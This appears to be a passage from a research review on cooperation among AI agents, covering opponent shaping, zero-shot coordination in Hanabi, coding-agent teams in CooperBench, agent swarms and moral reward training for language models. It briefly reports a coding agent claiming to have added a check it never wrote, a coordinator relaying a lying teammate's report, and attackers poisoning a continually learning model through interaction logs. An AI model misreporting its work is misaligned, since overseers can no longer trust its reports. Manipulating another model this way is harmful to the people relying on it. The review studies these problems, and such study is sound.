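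Weis and colleagues argue that large language models could learn to cooperate in the same way, since these models also train on varied data. They did not test this, and Liu and colleagues found in experiments that a longer history often made language models less cooperative. Varied training partners might correct this, but no one has shown that they do.

### When two shapers meet

Lee and colleagues studied what happens when different shaping methods compete in a tournament. Their own method, DUOS, trains a network to work out how an agent should update its policy, using only the agent's own payoffs and the moves it has seen. Most other methods need more information. M-FOS, for example, received the opponent's policy in most of the tournament's games, though a rival would be unlikely to reveal it.

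In the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS got a naive learner to cooperate in 92.9 per cent of rounds while cooperating in only 16.4 per cent itself. When the researchers replayed the matches with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the start, the naive learner cooperated in 14.1 per cent of rounds. The exploitation therefore depended on how DUOS changed its policy over time. With a copy of itself, DUOS reached almost complete cooperation. It had trained with both naive learners and copies of itself, and it learned to treat them differently.

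Training only against naive learners hurt M-FOS and SHAPER in the tournament's game of Chicken. If one agent goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both go straight, they crash and get 0. Naive learners give way under pressure, so M-FOS and SHAPER had learned to go straight. DUOS did not give way to them, and most of their encounters with it ended in crashes. M-FOS came last out of seven methods, while a naive learner came second. When they played Chicken against copies of themselves, M-FOS and SHAPER also did worse than any other method that played all the games.

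An agent can therefore do better by being easy to shape than by fighting for control. But if most agents yield, one that never yields can exploit them, so developers have an incentive to build agents that don't yield. The same race to commit can arise between programs that read each other's code. Training shapers against other shapers makes reciprocity more likely, but a developer that only wants to exploit today's naive learners has no reason to train them that way.

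### Larger groups

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small games between two agents. In a group, each agent learns from what all the others do, so one agent's influence on any other is weaker. Punishment is also less precise, because an agent that stops contributing to a shared fund to punish one free rider hurts everyone who contributed.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) extends Advantage Alignment to groups by adding a term for each of the other agents. The original paper tested the method in Commons Harvest, in which seven agents pick apples from six bushes. Five copies of the trained agent, playing with two agents that exploited the group, did significantly better than agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, including a version trained on the group's total reward. This is the best evidence that shaping can work beyond pairs,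 but the reported result came from the best of ten training runs, so it does not show how often training succeeds. The five copies also shared a policy, which agents from different developers would not.

### Agents with fixed weights

LOLA and ShapeLLM influence how an opponent's weights change during training. Most language models' weights stay fixed during use, so another agent can influence such a model only through its context or stored memory.

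The underlying mathematics still applies. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) proves a general version of the LOLA formula in which the opponent has an internal state that changes with experience. The formula reduces to LOLA when that state is the opponent's weights, and when it is the opponent's beliefs, the formula describes how to act to change them. Beliefs can be much easier to work with than weights, because a few probabilities may describe them and the update rule may be known. For example, the agent that used Bayes' rule to tell tit-for-tat from constant defection raised the odds of tit-for-tat ninefold after one cooperative move. A shaper that knew this could cooperate just often enough to keep the agent believing it was playing against tit-for-tat. Language models do not store their beliefs in such a convenient form, so a shaper would have to learn by trial and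 error what changes their behaviour.

Influence of this kind normally ends with the conversation, unless the agent keeps notes or a record of its partners. It can last longer if a developer trains the model on logs of its interactions. Garcia Segura and colleagues warn that agents with no access to a model's weights could exploit it if it learns continually from such data. One counterpart would usually supply little of the data, but an attacker running thousands of accounts could supply much more.

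## Coordinating with unfamiliar partners

Opponent shaping matters most when agents can gain by exploiting each other. Agents that share a goal lack that incentive, but they can still fail to coordinate, like the drivers who had learned different conventions for emergency vehicles. The problem is hardest in what researchers call zero-shot coordination, where separately trained agents have to work well together from their first encounter, with no time to learn each other's habits.

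### Why self-play creates private conventions

In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use a simple game to show what can go wrong. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9, but only if both players pull the same lever.

Suppose an agent starts by pulling levers almost at random, and by chance it pulls the third lever 12 per cent of the time and each of the others slightly less than 10 per cent. Its partner is a copy with the same habits. Pulling the third lever therefore scores 0.12 on average, more than any other, and the agent learns to pull it more often. The copy does too, which raises the lever's average score further, until both pull it every time and score 1.

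Another training run with a different random start may settle on the seventh lever. If each run is equally likely to end on any of the nine levers that pay 1, two separately trained agents match one time in nine and average 0.11. They would have scored 0.9 every time by both pulling the one lever that pays 0.9, but self-play trains agents to avoid it because an agent playing its own copy can score 1 with any of the others.

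An agent can score well with copies of itself by relying on a convention that only those copies share, even if it plays poorly with others. Researchers test for this with cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs.

In more complex games, these conventions become codes. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They must play cards of each colour in order of rank, from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. A player can give a hint that points out all of a partner's cards of one colour or one rank. Hints are limited, so agents learn to give them extra meaning. For example, *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) describes a convention in which hinting "blue" tells the partner to play its first card. Hu and colleagues found a pair of agents in which one used a colour hint to mean "discard your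 first card", while the other took it to mean "play your second card".

### Other-play

Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, trains an agent so that it cannot rely on arbitrary choices:

1. The designer lists the symmetries of the game, meaning the ways of relabelling it that change nothing important. The nine levers that pay 1 can swap places, but the odd lever cannot swap with any of them. In Hanabi, the colours are interchangeable, but the ranks are not, because a 1 has to come before a 2.
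2. In each training game, the agent and its copy see the game under different random relabellings. What one sees as blue may be red to the other.
3. The agent learns by ordinary reinforcement learning to get the highest average score across these relabellings.

Under other-play, an agent in the lever game that settles on the third lever averages 0.11, because its copy is equally likely to pull any of the nine interchangeable levers. If it settles on the odd lever, it gets 0.9, because no relabelling moves that lever. Other-play therefore leads agents to pick the odd lever, which self-play rejects. Hu and colleagues also prove that if one designer uses other-play and the game has no labels beyond its rules, the other designer can do no better than to use it too.

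They tested the method in Hanabi by adding it to SAD, a strong self-play algorithm, and to a version of SAD that also learned to predict whether a card was playable. They trained 12 agents with each method, using four network designs, and paired them with one another (cross-play). The 2020 scores are outdated, but they show how much self-play and cross-play scores can differ.

| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
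|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with card prediction and other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods looked equally good in self-play, but in cross-play the original SAD agents scored almost nothing. Card prediction helped even without other-play, probably because it encouraged agents to act on what the hints literally revealed.

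Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board game club, who each played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. With the other-play agent, people averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45 per cent of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85 per cent of games. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, so its good results with similar agents did not carry over to people. Cross-play is therefore a useful minimum test, but the range of partners matters.

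Other-play also removes only conventions that depend on the listed symmetries. One agent in the experiment used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that survives any shuffling of the colours because it treats them all the same way. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) reports that other-play agents tend to hint at a card's rank to show that it is playable. That convention is easier for another agent to find, but a partner that uses colour hints for the same purpose would still misread it.

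Outside a card game, a designer may not know the symmetries. Nobody has a list of all the equivalent ways to organise a codebase, for example. Hu and colleagues supplied the symmetries by hand and left discovering them to later work. Many choices that look equivalent in the abstract also have a customary answer in practice, which other-play deliberately ignores. Ignoring customs makes sense for agents with no shared background, but it wastes useful information when both partners know a convention, such as that traffic in their country keeps to the right.

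### Varied partners and varied environments

A designer can expose an agent to many kinds of partner instead of listing symmetries. In fictitious co-play, the designer first trains a group of agents separately by self-play, so that they develop different conventions. The group also includes copies saved early in training, before they became skilled. The designer then freezes the group and trains a new agent to do well with every member.

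This works best if the new agent can observe its partner before committing to a choice. In a single round of the lever game, training with partners that each settled on a different lever paying 1 does not help, since any choice matches only one partner in nine. None of the partners pulls the odd lever, so the new agent has no reason to pull it either. But if the same pair plays several rounds, the agent can learn to copy the lever its partner pulls. Researchers often test this kind of training in Overcooked, a video game in which cooks share a cramped kitchen and have many chances to adjust to each other.

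Hu and colleagues trained agents with a population in Hanabi but did not get good cross-play scores. They note that this would also have failed in the lever game. A better population might work, but none can include every partner an agent may meet. Agents trained by the same algorithm may also learn similar habits, so adding more of them may add less variety than their number suggests.

Off-belief learning instead limits what an agent infers from its partner's moves by having it interpret past moves as if they came from a fixed policy, such as choosing at random. A random player has no hidden reason for hinting "blue", so the hint conveys only that certain cards are blue. The agent then learns how best to act on that literal information. The designer can repeat the process with the learned policy as the new fixed one, so that conventions develop in a predictable order. The method reduces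 arbitrary codes without needing a list of symmetries. However, literal hints carry less information than coded ones, and the designers of both agents have to start from the same fixed policy.

In 2025, Jha and colleagues varied the environment instead of the partner. An agent that always trains in one kitchen can learn to fetch onions while its copy carries the plates. This habit may stop working if the stove and ingredients move every game, so the agent has to learn more general ways of sharing work. But varied environments do not remove every convention. In a lever game whose payoffs keep changing, one agent could learn to pull the leftmost of the best levers and another the rightmost. Each rule works in every version of the game when an agent plays with its own copy, but the two agents still fail when paired with each other.

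### Coding agents that can talk to each other

Language models have learned the same human languages and customs, and they can explain their plans. This gives them an advantage over agents trained from scratch on a single game and should make coordination easier, but tests on shared programming work show that a common language is not enough to ensure it.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks built from real open-source software. In each task, two agents must add different features to the same code. The features are compatible but usually affect overlapping parts of it. Each agent works on its own copy and cannot see its partner's edits, but the two can exchange messages at any time. A program then merges the changes, and the agents succeed only if the result passes the tests for both features.

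Pairs of agents built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25 per cent of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent that had to add both features. The gap was largest on medium-difficulty tasks, perhaps because agents had effort to spare for coordination on easy tasks and often failed the hardest ones even alone.

The agents spent up to 20 per cent of their steps communicating, but removing the message channel made no significant difference to their success. Messages did help them avoid editing the same lines. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, the rate of merge conflicts was 29.4 per cent, compared with 51.5 per cent otherwise. Even edits that merge without conflict can rest on incompatible assumptions. In one case, the agents agreed which lines each would change but never discussed the values their functions should use.

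Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts and looked for the causes of failure. In 42 per cent, one agent had clearly explained its work and the other proceeded as if that work did not exist. In 32 per cent, an agent failed to do what it had promised. In the remaining 26 per cent, the agents communicated poorly, for example by leaving a direct question unanswered. One agent that broke a promise had said it would add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner could not have seen this in advance.

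Successful pairs made their agreements specific. They divided the code by file or line number, confirmed who would do what, or offered each other a choice between fully described plans. Such behaviour was rare, and rewriting the prompts brought only small improvements. Khatua and colleagues suggest giving agents commitments they can check, such as the exact definition of a function that both will use.

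In a smaller experiment on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30 per cent with four. Some of this decline may be unrelated to coordination. If each agent had its own feature and each feature succeeded independently, a rate of 68.6 per cent for two agents would imply about 57 per cent for three and 47 per cent for four. The measured rates are lower, which is consistent with coordination becoming harder as agents are added.

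CooperBench is a demanding test of teamwork because it deliberately pairs features that interfere with each other and keeps the agents' work separate. A sensible manager would often give both features to one agent, or let the agents inspect each other's changes. The models tested also date from 2025, so current ones may do better. The result is still evidence against assuming that two agents that can each program and talk will make a good team.

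### When a team does better than one agent

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared teams with single agents on a wider range of tasks. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams and single agents had the same total computing budget, so a team could not do better just by using more computation.

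There were four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents worked separately, and a program joined their answers without checking them. In centralised teams, a coordinator divided the work and reviewed the results. In decentralised teams, the agents debated with one another. Hybrid teams had a coordinator but also allowed some direct discussion between agents.

The table gives the success rate of single agents and the relative change for two of the four kinds of team. A change of −50 per cent means the team succeeded half as often as single agents.

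| Task | Single agent | Independent agents | Team with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50.3% |

Financial analysis suited teams because the work could be divided. One agent could study regulatory news, another a company's filings and a third its operations, and the coordinator could combine their findings. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depended on the last. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, arranged the blocks and crafted the wall. A team might assign one agent to find the recipe, another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to do the crafting. The first two used up the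 budget without adding anything. All four kinds of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent on these tasks.

Adding agents changed performance by an average of −0.3 per cent across all the tasks and teams. Teams rarely gained much when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time, although decentralised teams still gained 5.6 per cent on the office tasks. If this pattern holds, better models will make teams unnecessary for more of today's tasks, though they may also make harder tasks worth dividing. For software repairs and command-line work, each combination covered only 20 examples, so small differences there mean little.

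Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew 17.2-fold among independent agents and 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator. These figures are estimates, based on records of the agents' work, of how much extra computation coordination failures caused, not counts of wrong answers. Teams failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of single agents. The larger figures also did not predict success once the analysis accounted for other features of the teams. They do support the narrower claim that mistakes spread further when nobody checks the agents' work before combining it.

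Larger teams also spend more of their effort on talking. Kim and colleagues fitted this formula to the number of reasoning turns used by a team of *n* agents:

turns = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

It predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, whereas single agents averaged 7.2. With a fixed budget, each turn therefore gets shorter, and the researchers conclude that the agents' reasoning becomes too thin beyond three or four agents. But the best team size depends on the model and the budget. In one of their tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building web applications used the fewest tokens each in teams of about eight, though total token use kept rising as teams grew.

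### Swarms of the same model

Anthropic tried much larger teams in experiments it published in August 2026. In one, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. Each agent had its own virtual machine and the same instructions. The agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new.

The swarm built on Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, while agents working independently in assigned areas found 21. This difference cannot be attributed to communication alone, because the swarm used 27 million tokens, compared with 6.5 million for the independent agents, and about half of its finds were outside the assigned areas. Within those areas, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods. The swarm's agents had built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw,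 so the two methods complemented each other.

An agent that misses a bug does not prevent another from finding one. In a second experiment, the agents depended on one another because each swarm of 10 to 80 agents had to build a single online fantasy game in 12 hours. Some swarms had instructions to form teams as they saw fit, some had prescribed roles, and some had one agent as chief executive. These arrangements made little difference, and all the games were bad.

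The models did differ in how they worked together. Agents built on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 often edited the same files, but their changes conflicted and they abandoned most of them. In runs with 80 agents, they completed few of the 876 and 980 sets of changes they respectively proposed. Agents built on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, largely by keeping to their own files. Only those built on Sonnet 5 both shared files and completed most of their changes. This is progress on the kind of overlap that caused agents to fail in CooperBench, but merged changes are not necessarily useful, as the quality of the games showed.

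Assigning one agent the role of chief executive in a prompt also helped much less than the coordinators did in Kim and colleagues' financial tasks. The two results do not conflict, because the work was different. A coordinator can help when the work has separable parts and the coordinator can judge the results. Giving an agent a title does not make the game easier to divide or make the agent better at judging games.

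### Why copies crowd one another

Another problem was that the agents in a swarm often made the same choices, because they all ran on the same model. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 of them created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a swarm had to build something impressive, its agents could have consulted one another, but more than half chose either a program that renders light realistically or a compiler that could compile itself. The agents also ran into similar problems.

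Whether this similarity helps depends on the task. In the lever game, two exact copies that face the same situation and do not choose at random always pull the same lever, so they score 1 without communicating. They would also succeed at any task that requires them to meet at the same place or pick the same file format. If the players instead score only when they pull different levers, the copies always score 0, while two players choosing independently at random succeed nine times in ten.

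Real agents are somewhere in between. If 18 of 30 agents choose the same branch name, two agents picked at random will both have chosen it about 35 per cent of the time. That would be a remarkable success rate if they were trying to agree on a name without talking, but it is a high collision rate when each agent needs a different name.

The same tendency can overload a shared resource. In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, the agents all tried to improve their chances by constantly asking for a slot. Asking more often might have given one agent an advantage if the others had been patient, but none gained an advantage because they all did it.

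Copies can avoid crowding if something makes them act differently. The simplest method is to number the agents and give each a different job. If they cannot agree on numbers, they can act at random, because agents running the same program can still make different random choices. Suppose ten agents want a connection that works only when exactly one of them uses it. If all ten try at every moment, none gets through. If each tries with a probability of one tenth, exactly one tries about 39 per cent of the time.

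Using models from different developers should also reduce crowding, but it may remove some of the shared habits that help copies agree. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more than those in its experiments because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude. A company that runs thousands of copies with the same instructions will benefit less from this variation. Its agents may work smoothly in a small trial where resources are plentiful, then all make the same bad decision at once when a resource runs short.

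### Locks and coordinators

Agents can also avoid duplicate work by claiming tasks. In an engineering project described by Anthropic, Claude agents worked in parallel on a C compiler, and each claimed a task through the code repository. If two tried to claim the same task, the second had to choose another. This was useful because, without a coordinator, the agents usually chose the "next most obvious" problem.

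A lock of this kind works only if different tasks lead to different problems. Lecture slides from UT Austin explain that when 16 agents tried to get the compiler to build Linux, they all ran into the same bug and their fixes collided. The solution was to compile most of the files with an established compiler and give each agent a different set to compile with the new one. The agents then saw different bugs and could work in parallel. Someone had to redesign the task so that it could be divided, and more discussion among the agents might not have achieved this.

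A coordinator can handle some of this dividing and can review the work before combining it. But it is a single point of failure. If it misunderstands the goal, the whole team may work on the wrong thing, and if it stops, the others may have nothing to do. It can also pass on a false report from one lying teammate to everyone else. In the web-research tasks, Kim and colleagues found that the ability of the agents doing the work mattered more than the coordinator's, so improving the coordinator is not always the best way to improve the team.

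In the same study, decentralised teams, which have no coordinator, did about as well on average as centralised ones, succeeding 47.7 per cent of the time compared with 46.3 per cent, at similar costs. A designer who worries about depending on one agent may therefore lose little by letting the agents check one another. Combining the two structures is less attractive, because hybrid teams used more than six times as many turns as a single agent and had the highest rate of coordination errors, at 12.4 per cent, compared with 3.2 per cent for decentralised teams and 1.8 per cent for centralised ones. These comparisons leave out the harm done when a coordinator breaks down or an attacker takes control of it, which would further favour teams that can work without one.

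## Training agents to cooperate when their interests conflict

Agents with conflicting interests may defect even when they understand each other perfectly, as in the prisoner's dilemma, whereas two coding agents that want the same program to work mainly need a way to divide the labour. Contracts and mediators deal with conflicting interests by changing the rules, but a developer usually has more control over its own agents than over the settings where they will work. The developer can train its agents to value something besides their own payoff, so that they cooperate even where the rules reward defection.

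### Cooperation over many steps

An agent in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates by choosing a single action. Cooperating on a real task takes many actions, and the agent has to learn how to carry them out. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, defined a class of games that captures this. They sort policies into cooperative and defecting ones, let pairs of policies play each other, and record the long-run payoffs:

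- R for each of two cooperators
- P for each of two defectors
- T for a defector whose partner cooperates
- S for a cooperator whose partner defects

The game is a sequential social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and agents have at least one of two motives to defect. One is greed (T > R), where exploiting a cooperator yields a higher payoff than cooperating with it. The other is fear (P > S), where defecting protects an agent from being exploited. The prisoner's dilemma has both motives, a stag hunt has only fear, and Chicken has only greed.

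In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples that grow back. Each agent can fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a time. Firing gives no reward directly, but removing the other agent leaves the shooter alone with the apples. Agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce and removal lasted long, and to gather peacefully when apples were plentiful. In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and a capture gives more reward if both are close by. The wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger.

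Both games can have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma when summarised in a two-by-two table, yet larger neural networks led to more defection in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues' explanation is that a larger network can learn harder behaviours. In Gathering the harder behaviour is defection, because aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder than picking apples. In Wolfpack it is cooperation, because hunting as a pair is harder than hunting alone. Agents that cared more about the future also defected more, although in the theory of repeated games such agents find it easier to cooperate. In Gathering, this was probably because removing a rival benefits the agent only later.

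These networks were tiny by current standards, but the results are a reason not to assume that greater capability affects cooperation the same way in every kind of dilemma.

### Guilt and envy as rewards

One way to make a learner cooperate is to change its reward. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, borrowed a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had used to explain why people often share. For two agents, it is

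utility = own payoff − α × (amount by which the other is ahead) − β × (amount by which the agent itself is ahead)

The weight α measures something like envy, and β something like guilt. With more than two agents, the formula averages the differences over all the other agents.

In the prisoner's dilemma used here, a lone defector gets 3 and is 3 ahead, so its utility is 3 − 3β. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 2 and leaves neither ahead, so cooperating is the best response to a cooperator if β is above 1/3. A lone cooperator gets 0 and is 3 behind, so its utility is −3α. Mutual defection gives each agent 1, so defecting remains the best response to a defector however large the guilt term β is. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the utilities are as follows.

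| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | −3, 1.5 |
| A defects | 1.5, −3 | 1, 1 |

The game is now a stag hunt, with one equilibrium where both agents cooperate and another where both defect. Neither agent gains by exploiting a cooperator any more, but cooperating is still risky because the other might defect. With these weights, A should cooperate only if it thinks the probability that B will cooperate is above 8/9. Without envy (α = 0), the threshold is 2/3.

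A simple altruist, by contrast, adds *w* times the other agent's payoff to its own. In this game, it cooperates with everyone if *w* is above 1/2 and with nobody if *w* is below 1/2, regardless of trust or how its partner behaves.

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents in Cleanup, the river-cleaning game, and in Harvest, where apples stop growing back if agents pick too many. Agents could fine one another, and each fine took 1 from the reward of the agent imposing it and 50 from its target's. Each agent saw a running total of everyone's recent rewards, which the program used to calculate that agent's guilt and envy.

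Ordinary learners did badly in both games. In Cleanup, guilt solved the problem, and two agents in each group of five consistently cleaned large amounts of waste. Envy did not help there, since fining an idle agent does not teach it to clean. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but a single envious agent could protect the apples by fining the agents that took too many. This was wasteful, because the fines used up a large part of what the group earned.

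Overharvesting brings an immediate reward but does its damage much later, so a learner struggles to connect the two. Guilt and envy penalize the agent while it is still picking the apples. When the researchers delayed these penalties, the benefit disappeared. Their best results came with β at only 0.05, but this is not comparable with the threshold of 1/3 above, because the agents incurred the penalty at every step, based on a running total.

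A developer could instead reward every agent with the group's total payoff. Hughes and colleagues object that each agent then gets credit for others' work, a problem that worsens as the group grows, and that agents may learn to rely on the particular partners they trained with. Their own method requires each agent to see what the others earn, which rivals may not share. They also describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable", because guilt sustained cooperation only when enough of the group had it.

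### Moral rewards for language models

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, applied altered rewards to a language model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. It played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation paid 3, mutual defection 1, lone defection 4 and lone cooperation 0. The prompt showed the payoffs and the last round, and called the actions "action1" and "action2" so that the model would not simply recall what it had read about the game. The researchers compared four rewards:

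- the agent's own points
- the two players' combined points, which they call utilitarian
- a penalty of 3 for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated, and nothing otherwise, which they call deontological
- the agent's own points minus that penalty

The model rewarded for its own points learned to defect when trained against tit-for-tat. A far-sighted selfish player would have cooperated with tit-for-tat, so the model seems to have learned only from each round's points. The utilitarian reward led to mutual cooperation. Under the deontological reward, the model almost never defected against a cooperator. With the combined reward, it also learned to avoid this, but it cooperated and defected about equally often across the five training runs.

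The differences became clearer when the trained models played with a partner that moved at random and the actions had new names. The deontological model mostly copied its partner's previous move. The utilitarian model cooperated almost every time, whatever its partner had done, even in a game where both players would have earned more by choosing the action that stood for defection. It had evidently learned to pick the cooperative action rather than to work out what would benefit both players.

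Tennant and colleagues also trained models to be selfish for the first half of their training, then switched them to a moral reward. In later tests, these models played much like those trained only on moral rewards. This suggests that a developer can correct a selfish agent without retraining it from scratch, at least in a game this small.

It is less certain how far the training generalises. The models behaved in four other matrix games roughly as they had in training, but *MoralReason* (2025) argues that these games were too similar to the training games to prove that a moral principle had carried over. One of the original researchers' own checks supports this objection. The model's behaviour changed when they swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2" after training, because it had attached a meaning to the words themselves.

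Developers can also train agents by imitation. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) computes the best action under a chosen utility function and fine-tunes GPT-4o on those actions, using one function for a purely self-interested agent and another for a morally motivated one. This makes the intended values explicit, but developers still have to write them as a formula.

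Prompting takes fewer resources than training but is less reliable, as Piche and colleagues found when they prompted models to use a strategy like tit-for-tat. Presenting a dilemma in moral terms gets some models to cooperate but not others. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) found that in a prisoner's dilemma framed as a decision about green production, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o stayed relatively cooperative, while DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B cooperated little with any kind of opponent.

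### Cooperating with strangers

Agents trained to cooperate also have to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. For reinforcement learning agents, the standard test was Melting Pot, a set of games that measures how well an agent copes with new social partners (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025, *SocialJax*). The 2024 Concordia contest adapted the idea to language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

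The contest took place in text. Agents described what they wanted to do, and a language model acting as game master decided what happened. There were five kinds of scenario:

- contestants on a reality show discuss and then play short games such as the prisoner's dilemma
- friends with different favourites choose a pub, which may turn out to be closed
- merchants haggle over fruit
- workers decide whether to strike for higher wages or keep earning while others strike
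- the elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and have to keep their own villagers on side

In some runs, copies of the entered agent made up most of the group, which tested whether their cooperation could withstand a few outsiders. In others, the agent joined a majority that already had its own way of behaving. Smith and colleagues designed most of the scenarios so that an agent could do well for itself only by finding gains for everyone. They scored each result from 0 (the worst possible in that scenario) to 1 (the best).

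Twenty-five teams entered agents for the final evaluation. All had to use the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so they competed through prompts, memory and other supporting code. The average score was 0.426. Only five entries did significantly better than the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational agent", and many did worse. Scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, following conventions, coordination or discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The best entries differed from the baseline mainly in being better at persuasion, while the worst were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

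An altruistic aim alone did not lead to a high rank. An entry called FairAltruisticV2 came 21st of 26, five places below the baseline, though a name is a poor guide to how an agent works. The order also changed when agents had stronger partners. When the five best entries and the baseline played one another, the entry that had ranked first came last on the contest's main rating, and the one that had ranked fourth won.

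The scores were low partly because the model was small, even for its time, and sometimes produced irrelevant text. Several teams also reported much higher scores in the development scenarios than in the final ones. They may have tuned their agents to the examples they could see, a problem that tests with unfamiliar agents are meant to expose.

### Dilemmas with high stakes

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 1,535 stories about subjects such as military escalation and election manipulation. GPT-5.1 wrote the stories from a catalogue of AI risks, fitting each to one of six simple games. In one story, a defence minister must choose between limiting autonomous weapons and building them faster while a rival makes the same choice. The table shows, for nine of the 15 models, the percentage of choices that served the two sides' combined payoff.

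| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Coordination | All six games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98 | 70 | 91 | 87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84 | 84 | 78 | 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75 | 72 | 92 | 79 |
| GPT-4o | 79 | 72 | 66 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59 | 31 | 81 | 63 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18 | 85 | 89 | 63 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9 | 31 | 92 | 46 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8 | 26 | 85 | 46 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 20 | 88 | 35 |
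| Average of all 15 | 47 | 57 | 80 | 61 |

Altering agents' rewards to give them a sense of guilt turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but GPT-5.2 cooperated in only 31 per cent of stag hunts, less often than in the prisoner's dilemma. Agents with no incentive to exploit others may still choose the safe option of not cooperating.

Cobben and colleagues report that changing the rules also improved outcomes here, by up to 31 per cent, and that mediation worked best. Training agents and designing mechanisms are therefore better seen as complements than as alternatives.

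Each model gave a single answer to a hypothetical question, usually as an adviser to someone in the story. In the weapons example, Claude Opus 4.5 recommended the limit and Grok 4.1 Fast recommended acceleration. If two rival ministers followed these recommendations, the one advised by Claude would get the worst outcome in the story. The benchmark counts Claude's answer as a success because it scores each choice by what would be best if both sides cooperated.

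### Free-riding by reasoning models

Some experiments suggest that training models to reason makes them less cooperative. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to a pool, which grew by 60 per cent before the members shared it equally. If all seven used the same pool, an agent got back only about 0.23 tokens for each one it contributed. Agents could join a group whose members could reward and punish one another, or one without these powers. Each token spent on punishment took three from its target. The prompts did not tell the agents what to aim for.

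| Model | Average contribution | Share of free riders |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, contributed less on average than the others. More reasoning effort raised o3-mini's average contribution, but the highest setting also produced many free riders, defined as agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer. At that setting the agents earned an average of 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 they would have received if nobody had contributed or punished anyone.

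People who played a similar game contributed 18.3 tokens on average and punished more often than they rewarded. The models that cooperated best used almost no punishment. This approach worked among copies of a cooperative model, but the experiment did not test what would happen if a free rider joined them.

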